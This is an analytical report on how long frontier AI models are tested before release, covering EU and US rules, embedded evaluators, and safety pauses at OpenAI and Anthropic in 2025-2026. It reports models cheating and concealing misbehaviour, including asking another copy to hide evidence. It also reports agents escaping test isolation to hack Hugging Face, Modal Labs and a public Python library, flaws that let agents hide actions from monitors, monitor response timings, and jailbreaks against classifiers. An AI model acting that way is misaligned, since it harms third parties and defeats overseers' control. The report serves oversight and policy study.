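METR didn't blame a lack of time for its uncertain result, but more time might have helped. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so it could have rewritten them, closed the loopholes and run the tasks again. It would also have needed longer tasks, because 270 hours is far beyond the range its current set can measure reliably. Even with good access to a model, an evaluator still needs better tests, and someone has to build those, preferably before the model arrives.

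Pre-release testing cannot detect some risks, however long it lasts. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and shared cases in which Sol cheated or concealed misbehaviour, including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. If a future model showed much less of this behaviour, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Checking for that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

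A model can also do harm before a company schedules its release. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR argued that staff could misuse a model, the model could act against its makers' intentions inside the company, or someone could steal its weights. It called for evaluations to begin earlier in development. METR's current proposals focus on incidents inside the company, whether the company's agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Testing a finished model for an extra month would answer few of those questions.

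### What a longer evaluation costs

Longer evaluations can delay a release and take up the time of the developer's employees, who have to supervise the access and answer questions. They can also increase security risks if they give outsiders more access for longer. Someone could leak what they learned about the safeguards or misuse a version of the model that lacks them. An evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally carry one company's technical knowledge to another.

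Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, restricted access and a dedicated contact for the evaluators. But those measures also need staff time, and the researchers acknowledge that the employees who know how to set them up may not be available.

A month of testing may also be wasted if the developer retrains the model in the meantime. A sensible compromise would be to give evaluators an early checkpoint so they can build and debug their tests, then reserve several days for testing the final model with its finished safeguards. This would help with both Apollo's need for new experiments on Opus 4.6 and UK AISI's need for a last check on GPT-5.5.

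Developers can also gain time by continuing to test after launch. OpenAI, for example, planned to search automatically for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 for as long as the model was in use. Later testing works fairly well for filters, which a company can change at any time. But once the model is public, attackers can search for the same weaknesses and may find them first.

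## Do any rules set a minimum time for review?

No law in the EU or the US appears to set a minimum number of days for testing an AI model before release. The closest thing is a figure of 20 business days in a voluntary European code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. American state laws set deadlines for publishing documents and reporting incidents. The US government tests some models before release, but has not published a minimum length for those tests.

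### The European figure of 20 business days

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. The Act does not specify how long this should take, but its code of practice gives some guidance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for signatories to give evaluators time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their tests. The appropriate time depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. Appendix 3.4 gives "a period of at least 20 business days" as an example of what "is appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods".

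Because the 20-day figure is an example and covers only "most" cases, a signatory could defend a shorter test, but it would need a good argument. The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk, so 20 days is more than a suggestion.

The 20 days cover designing the tests and analyzing the results as well as running the tests. A team could spend two weeks building tests on an early checkpoint, one week running them on the release candidate and one week studying the results. Only five of those 20 business days would go to testing the version that people will use. The code sets no separate minimum for testing the final version. It also requires "adequate staffing" without giving a number of people or hours.

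The appendix applies to the company's own testers as well as outsiders. Signatories promise to finish a full risk assessment before they put a model on the EU market, so days of testing after launch don't count.

### Exceptions

A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that add no material risk, and have no known differences in design or safeguards that suggest greater danger. A mid-priced model such as Claude Sonnet 5 might qualify, but a new flagship normally wouldn't, because companies release flagships to outperform the previous one.

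The older model must have gone through the full assessment itself or been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. This keeps small updates from adding up unnoticed.

A company can also go without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days, the same length as the evaluation itself. Signatories must also leave a safety margin for weak elicitation, so in principle a company that tests for only a few days should hold its model to a stricter limit.

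Lighter tests that companies run during training, many of them automated, don't have to meet the appendix's standards. Companies can also reuse earlier work that still applies to the new model, so a minor update might not need the full four weeks.

### Signatories and legal force

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the 20-day figure. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign, and TechInformed found no Chinese companies on the initial list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act if it covers their models, but they have to demonstrate compliance in another way.

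Signatories avoid some paperwork because the Commission accepts the code as a way to show compliance, and Bertuzzi reported that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But following the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, so a signatory could give evaluators 20 days and still break the law. A company would not automatically break the law by giving them only 10 days.

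The code is also used to assess companies that never signed it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight companies' use of outside testers before release with Appendix 3.4 and the related appendix on outside evaluators. The eight companies included Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million and restrict access to a model (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Another regulation, in force since 10 August, governs how the Commission runs its own evaluations, including the technical access that companies must provide and the choice of independent experts (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing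 Act*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Companies whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions about their evaluation duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

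It is unclear how far the office can supervise testing while it is under way. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Lawyers whom Constantin told about this exemption think it prevents the office from supervising pre-release testing, but Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. If the lawyers are right, the main risk for a company that tests too briefly is what the office does after launch.

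The office should at least learn how long the tests lasted. Signatories report on each model, describing the access and other resources they gave to internal and external testers, and Appendix 3.4 lists time as one of those resources. They normally deliver this report by launch, but if the office considers a company to be acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The interim report has to justify the release but doesn't have to describe the testers' resources, so the office might not see that information until three weeks after the public gets the model.

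The public may never see them, because companies publish only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, complains that companies don't have to disclose when or why they stop testing as a decision in its own right. Signatories must keep records of their key decisions on risk assessment and give them to the office if it asks, so her complaint is a little too strong for them, but it is fair where the public is concerned. She proposes a public classification of such choices, which would reveal short tests but not forbid them.

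No signatory is known to have publicly reported meeting the 20-day figure, or four working weeks, for a particular model. METR's three-week evaluation of GPT-5 came close, but Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra a month after enforcement began. That alone doesn't prove a breach, since other evaluators may have had longer and the figure is only an example.

### AEF-1, a standard without a number

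Evaluators have also tried to set their own terms. AEF-1, a 2025 standard associated with the AI Evaluator Forum, sets "minimum operating conditions" for external evaluations, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Charnock and colleagues, who quote this condition, mention no minimum number of days in the standard. They criticise both AEF-1 and the EU code for not explaining when an evaluator needs each kind of access.

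A requirement for "sufficient" time lets an evaluator ask for more when a test is new or difficult, which a fixed number of days might discourage. But a company can dispute it more easily. An evaluator given six days can show that this falls short of a 20-day minimum, but would have to argue about whether six days was sufficient, perhaps with a company whose next model it also hopes to test.

AEF-1 might still give evaluators more time indirectly. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies and evaluators could spend less time negotiating terms by following emerging standards. If an agreement that used to take a week is ready in advance, the evaluator can start a week earlier without delaying the launch.

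### Four weeks against the release schedule

OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest flagships came out 56 to 84 days after the ones before them, so a test of twenty business days, or four calendar weeks, would take up between a third and half of the gap. A company can build its next model while evaluators test the current one, so it could adopt the European figure and still release a flagship every two months.

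However, each model would come out later. Suppose a company increases the time it gives evaluators from one week to four. Its next launch and every later one slip by three weeks, but the launches remain 56 days apart. The company loses no releases, but it does lose three weeks of selling each new model.

That matters because rivals release models in the meantime. At the industry's 2026 pace of one flagship about every eight days, the rivals of a company that releases one every 56 days would launch about three during a four-week test. A leading model typically stays ahead for seven weeks, so a company that holds one back for three more weeks while its rivals don't wait loses more than 40% of that time.

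The best argument for a common minimum is that no company would fall behind if they all waited the same three weeks. This explains why a company might support a rule it wouldn't follow alone. The European code only partly solves the problem. Of Segreto's seven developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the relevant chapter, while Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on the list. Even a signatory could in principle launch in the US first, because the code ties its full assessment to release on the EU market.

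Outside evaluators might struggle to keep up under such a rule. If each flagship model took 28 days to review, one team could cover only two developers that each launch a flagship every 56 days. The European Commission is still working with experts on what qualifications and independence it should require of evaluators. Strict requirements would make the results more credible but could leave fewer people to do the work.

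### American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law regulating the largest AI developers, but none of these laws appears to set a minimum testing period.

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. A large developer must also say how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't specifically require it to say for how many days. If the law had applied in 2025, xAI probably couldn't have waited six weeks after Grok 4's launch to publish its model card. But a company can meet the deadline by writing the report faster or by testing less.

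New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that describe how they manage severe risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the only one of the three that requires annual independent audits, beginning in 2028. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the auditor checks whether the company complied with the law's section on safety frameworks. A company's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor could catch a company that promised third parties four weeks and gave them one, but would have little to check if the framework promised nothing about time. At Anthropic's recent pace of a model every 30 days, an annual audit would cover about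 12 launches that had already happened.

Huxiu notes that the California and Illinois laws partly apply to development. California, for example, counts the computing power a company uses for retraining when determining whether a model is large enough for its law to cover. But the main disclosure duties begin at deployment.

The table puts the fixed times in these laws next to those in the European code.

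| Rule | What it covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Evaluating a model | At least 20 business days, as an example |
| EU code | Confirming the company's safety framework | At least two weeks before launch |
| EU code | Full model report to the AI Office | By launch, or up to 15 business days later |
| EU code | First report of a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California SB 53 | Public transparency report | By deployment |
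| California SB 53 | Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | Report of a critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audit | Every year from 2028 |

Lawmakers have been much more willing to set deadlines for reporting incidents than to require a minimum testing time before release. A late report is easy to recognise because the deadline is counted from when the company learns of the incident. A minimum testing time would require lawmakers to decide what counts as testing, which checkpoint to use and whether a small update needs the full time.

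The European code also limits how long companies can delay findings from evaluators who work after launch. Signatories promise to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and to versions with fewer safeguards, unless a model is similarly safe to an older one. The evaluators can't be made to wait more than 30 business days to publish, except in unusual cases such as when publishing would increase the risk. Evaluators who test before release often have weaker rights. METR, for example, has accepted terms under which OpenAI could block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

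### Testing by the US government

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, does much of the US government's testing. In August 2024, its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to reviews too.

Companies entered these arrangements by agreement, and no known public document sets how long CAISI gets to test a model. Its only confirmed testing periods, for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, lasted one week each, a quarter of the European figure. The short-lived US request that British testers wait concerned the order of testing, not how long CAISI should have.

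An informal arrangement can still influence a release, as the government review of Mythos 5 did. But if the agreement sets no minimum length, a company can satisfy it with a very short review, and outsiders have no standard to cite if they object.

### Waiting periods, embedded evaluators and periodic reviews

A minimum testing period before public release doesn't prevent harm that a model causes inside the company before then. Lawmakers or companies could instead require a fixed waiting period before staff begin using a new model. Testers would then have guaranteed time with the model before engineers rely on it and before anyone announces a launch date.

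Such a rule would be a heavy burden on companies that use their best models to write code and do research, because it would slow work on their next model as well as delay the current one. It would also be hard to define, since testing a model is itself a kind of internal use, and hard for outsiders to enforce. A company could leave the model untouched for the whole period and still comply. A condition like OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra, which had to pass alignment tests before internal use, ensures that some testing happens but lets the company finish it quickly. Requiring both a test and a minimum period would address both weaknesses but burden companies more.

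Evaluators could also work inside the company continuously, as Charnock and colleagues recommend in *Embedded Assessments*. These independent evaluators would have access to internal systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. They would publish detailed reports at least every three months and carry out extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Regular inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

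This would save much of the time that evaluators now lose at the start of each test, because they would already know the company's tools and people and could follow a model through training without waiting for a checkpoint. Trials so far have been much smaller. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't query the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which often made mistakes.

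The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. This raises the same worries about leaks and staff time as any longer evaluation, and an embedded evaluator may also uncover something that leads to a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues propose supervision, vetting and a waiting period before evaluators can take certain other jobs. They also want companies to be able to remove sensitive details from a report but not unwelcome findings. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed a government version, with EU safety teams inside the companies.

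Embedded evaluators wouldn't automatically get more time with each new model. The proposal focuses on how companies use AI internally, and a team busy with monitoring systems might spend no longer on a release candidate than METR does now. Quarterly reports would also come too late for many launches. At one model every 30 days, Anthropic would release about three between reports. The team could warn the company sooner, but the public would have to wait for the next report.

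Periodic reviews of a whole company would be easier to arrange. They don't depend on one launch, so a company has less reason to hurry them, and evaluators can plan their staffing months ahead. But companies keep releasing models between reviews. Anthropic released at least four from April to July, between METR's two wide risk assessment exercises of 2026. Charnock and colleagues accept periodic reviews only as a stopgap until continuous ones are feasible, and want them to last as long as the evaluators need, with follow-up after important events. A large jump in ability in a new model would be an obvious reason to follow up, but that would again raise the question of how long the company should wait for the results.

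## Have safety problems delayed development or release?

Safety problems at OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed the release of new models and stopped the training of models still in development, but rarely for more than a few weeks. Most of the known delays came after July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked another company.

| Date | What the company held up | Length | Reason |
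|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | OpenAI: voice mode for GPT-4o | about a month | Refusals, product quality, computing capacity |
| July 2025 | OpenAI: release of an open-weight model | about three weeks | More safety tests |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI: some training of its latest models | two weeks | Hugging Face attack, Astra's hacking ability |
| August 2026 | OpenAI: some work on GPT-6 Astra, and its release | no confirmed figure | Astra's hacking ability |
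| Summer 2026 | Anthropic: some training and testing | no confirmed figure | Break-ins by Claude during tests |
| 20 Sept to 1 Oct 2026 | OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model reached the internet |
| 28 Sept 2026 | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | no confirmed figure | Risk of unauthorised actions |
| Nov 2026 to Jan 2027 | Anthropic: training of its next model | at least six weeks | A higher safety standard |

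Google, Meta and xAI have no confirmed safety delays. Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its expected June release, reportedly because candidate models improved too little. Meta delayed its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, for a similar reason in 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal. Companies rarely announce launch dates far ahead, so the table probably omits delays that outsiders never heard about.

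### An open-weight model in 2025

The clearest early case is OpenAI's delay of its first open-weight language model in several years. On 11 July 2025, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that OpenAI would not launch the model the following week as planned. He wanted time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and said that the company could not take the weights back once they were public.

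OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August. It also published a study in which its staff fine-tuned the model to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. A few months earlier, testers had complained that OpenAI did this kind of work only on older, weaker models. Altman had already postponed the launch in June, but attributed that delay to an unexpected research result, so only the last three weeks of the wait count as a safety delay.

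No known incident prompted this postponement. OpenAI also had an unusually strong reason to wait, because it could not have reversed the release.

### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced for the tests, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The models got around the controls that should have isolated them, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had not instructed them to target Hugging Face.

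The agents, which were trying to get a higher score on the test, also attacked Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing The Verge, reported that OpenAI didn't catch the intrusion when it happened. The company later began a broad review of what its models had been doing. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

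Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents between 30 July and 9 September. The instructions for its hacking tests described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real systems. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) also mentions this incident. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

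These four cases don't include the 19 unauthorised actions that UK AISI reported in August, because the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. Meta also had an incident, in which a model it was developing hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company misconfigured the test, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), a news report on the US congressman's website.

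A longer review before launch would probably not have prevented any of this. Such a review checks the refusals and filters that will protect the public product, and the developers had deliberately weakened those protections for these tests. More testing could even have made things worse, because each hacking test run in a badly isolated environment gives the model another chance to get out.

### The case for reviewing models before staff use them

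METR warned in 2025 that reviewing a model just before its public release does not address dangers that arise earlier. Its essay compares pre-release testing with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Those tests work well because the main danger is to customers, who are unlikely to be hurt before the product is sold. METR thought powerful AI had more in common with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which need strong security long before anyone uses them.

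The Hugging Face attack closely matches METR's warning that an AI agent might pursue an unintended goal during training or internal use. METR recommended that companies test for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use, forecast what their next models will be able to do, and avoid building any that their safeguards can't handle. It still wanted companies to run pre-release tests, which can stop outsiders from misusing a model, but considered these tests insufficient, though likely necessary.

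METR also pointed out that training is harder to undo than release. A company can withdraw a public model or tell its staff to stop using it, but someone could still steal the weights. Pausing further training doesn't protect the weights of existing models, so a company can avoid this risk only by delaying the start of a model's training.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

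In a separate case, Astra, then unreleased, did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the finding on 7 August, the morning after the company reached it. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

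On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for successful answers or actions. The company used the time to strengthen and attack its own research environments and to extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused part of its development over safety concerns.

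OpenAI gave mixed accounts of the reason. By 30 July, Altman had said that the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause training. In August, the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the attack had made them more urgent. In its own post, OpenAI cited both the attack and Astra's test results.

OpenAI would have had to act on the Astra finding even without the attack. Its framework requires adequate safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The framework doesn't specify how long a pause must last, so OpenAI could resume each piece of work once it judged the safeguards adequate.

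Astra went on sale on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. The slowdown may have given some testers more time, but it also interrupted testing. On 18 August, 16 days before the launch, many of Astra's training and evaluation workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI limited the disruption by moving safety and alignment work first. Anthropic also interrupted testing when it suspended some external hacking tests to improve their containment. A company can therefore pause development without giving evaluators more time.

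### What OpenAI added before internal use

Astra had to pass alignment tests before OpenAI could use it internally. OpenAI called these tests "blocking", meaning that a model that fails them cannot move on. It did not publish how long the tests lasted or how long it restricted staff use afterwards.

Internal use also improved the later public release. OpenAI based its system for spotting misaligned behaviour among customers' agents on the one it had built for its staff, and its internal experience with Astra shaped the launch safeguards. Internal use can therefore serve as a long test under realistic conditions, provided the model is safe enough for staff to use.

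The August monitoring rules covered training as well as internal use. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system flags a problem. If the problem is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have up to 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should stop the activity if they can't. An agent could therefore keep working for an hour after the system flags it. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

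By November, OpenAI also required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Training now takes place offline. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Staff can also order a research job to stop, and its output ends within 35 seconds of the order. That doesn't include the time people need to notice a problem and decide what to do.

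In October, the outside groups METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in these systems that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but BNN Bloomberg reported that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones, according to Gangwar. Fixed waits otherwise exist mostly as proposals. This one is narrower than a ban on all internal use, but it protects the work where a misaligned model could do lasting harm by influencing its successors.

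### September 2026

Despite its new controls, OpenAI had another incident in September, when one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents attacked hardened virtual machines, looked for new routes to the internet and tried to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. One was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web uses. Brotli's developers had fixed the fault in the source code in February without knowing it was a security problem, but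 had not released a new version.

During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had a specific task and a condition for resuming. In a statement at the time, the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," but it alone decided when it was confident enough.

OpenAI still released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days after the pause began. Both must have been nearly ready by then, and a weakness in the training environment is little evidence of whether a finished model is safe to sell. But a customer who read about the pause could easily have assumed that it applied to launches too.

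On 28 September, OpenAI held back the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

According to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the concerns were about whether the model stayed within its authorised scope and reported accurately to the user. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly defined those terms. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed would not necessarily fix the cause of the failures. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported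 the delay but noted that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

GPT-6.1 Astra is also a good reason to test small updates carefully. It was numbered as a minor version, and OpenAI decided to hold it back only 25 days after launching GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Extra persistence in the next version could have undone some of that improvement, and a company that tested only for new dangerous knowledge might not have noticed.

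The length of this delay is unclear. OpenAI later released models numbered GPT-6.1 and launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after announcing the delay.

### Anthropic's two delays

According to Axios, Anthropic said in August that its safety guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Two weeks later, on 1 September, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had paused some of its own work and had since resumed most of it under new safeguards. There is no confirmed figure for how long the pause lasted.

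Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, so this one was probably still months from release. Anthropic wanted time to better secure its weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

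Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is reasonable, since a leading model typically stays ahead for only about seven weeks. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that pace, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

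Customers may not notice a gap between releases, however. Anthropic can keep improving and releasing models built on its existing base model while it waits, as OpenAI did with the versions of GPT-5 before GPT-5.5. The delay also doesn't guarantee that testers will have more time with the next model once it is finished, because Anthropic could try to make up the lost weeks then.

### Staged release

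Companies can also keep a launch date but limit who gets the model. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis' index on 28 October 2026, when only selected users had access to the model. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited number of organisations.

Releasing a model to trusted partners first limits how many people can attack it while the developer looks for remaining weaknesses. The developer can also change its filters or withdraw access more easily than after a general launch. OpenAI was still searching for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 when it gave the model to trusted partners, 13 days before everyone else. Outside evaluators have often had less than 13 days.

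But those days help only if someone uses them for testing and the results can change the next step. Early customers have no duty to look for flaws or report them. OpenAI also announced the timetable for Astra's wider release on the first day, before it could learn much from the first users. A stronger arrangement would be to widen access only when set conditions are met, without fixing a date in advance.

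Staged release does nothing about accidents during training or testing. Nor does it protect the weights from theft, since the developer holds them throughout.

### Does review set the schedule?

Companies sometimes slow down because of what their reviews find, even without a public embarrassment. OpenAI postponed its open-weight model without any known incident, restricted work on Astra after internal tests, and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's own standard.

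Even so, incidents probably gave those reviews more force. In 2024, OpenAI squeezed its catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o into a week and launched on time, despite staff complaints. Before July 2026, there is no confirmed case of OpenAI or Anthropic announcing that a new flagship model had failed a safety review and would come out late. Two months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI held back a flagship model over the risk of unauthorised actions, the same kind of behaviour that caused the attack. Without the attack, OpenAI might have decided that the model was good enough to release.

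The delays have so far had little visible effect on how often OpenAI releases models. GPT-6 Astra came out 56 days after GPT-5.6, sooner than the company's 2026 average of 68 days, even though OpenAI had slowed work on it in August. The next gap, to GPT-6.2 Astra, was 75 days and included both the September pause and the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra. Either gap might have been shorter without the interruptions. Some of the effect may appear later, because the largest training run OpenAI put on hold was for a future model.

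Commercial pressure discourages longer delays. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) argues that companies must outpace competitors to earn back what they spend on scaling AI, citing a Goldman Sachs estimate of more than $7 trillion over five years. But investors don't always punish a delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the six-week wait, less than two weeks after the company went public, though other news may have caused the rise.

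The company developing a model currently sets the safety standard, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has passed. Barez welcomed OpenAI's willingness to stop a release but wanted independent oversight of such decisions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down." He also thought companies still lacked serious preventative controls and should have used the extra time to build them.

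OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts much of this. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he expects voluntary slowdowns to become common until companies share safety standards, and that he wants today's voluntary frameworks to become mandatory, with outside enforcement. He also argues that the need to build defences is the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly. Kahn calls this circular because the same danger would then justify both slowing down and speeding up.

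Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay in training if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. Extending the delay after naming a month, while rivals are still releasing models, would be better evidence that safety review determines the company's schedule than the first six weeks of delay were.

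## What flaws were found after release, and how soon?

Flaws in new AI products often come to light within days. In five of the seven cases below, users or outside researchers found a flaw within about two days of launch, even though some of the products had already undergone thousands of hours of testing. The most disruptive case was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic switched off on US government orders three days after launch. These seven cases are unusually well documented, so they don't show how often such flaws occur.

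### How Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. To keep users from exploiting the underlying model's hacking abilities, it relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that spot potentially harmful requests and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The US government, UK AISI, private companies and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

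Anthropic also ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find. At launch, SecurityWeek correctly reported that the bounty had lasted over 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak. Nearly all of those hours were spent attacking Opus 4.8, a different model that Anthropic had fitted with similar safeguards. In the system card, Anthropic describes a public contest in which people made about 100,000 attempts to jailbreak that model, or roughly 1,000 hours of effort by its estimate. They found two jailbreaks, and each worked on only one fairly simple task.

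A smaller private contest used Fable 5 itself and drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. If each took as long as the average attempt in the public contest, the total was only about 20 hours of work. Anthropic acknowledged that the private contest was brief, and that contestants in both could not heavily automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block.

UK AISI attacked the final launch version of the safeguards and did better. Within a few hours it had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about hacking. After about two more days, it could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete one. The institute called these interim results from "a compressed testing window" and was still testing on launch day. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, needed five days to adapt an older jailbreak to the launch safeguards,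 again on Opus 4.8. The adapted jailbreak worked on only one of the harder tasks.

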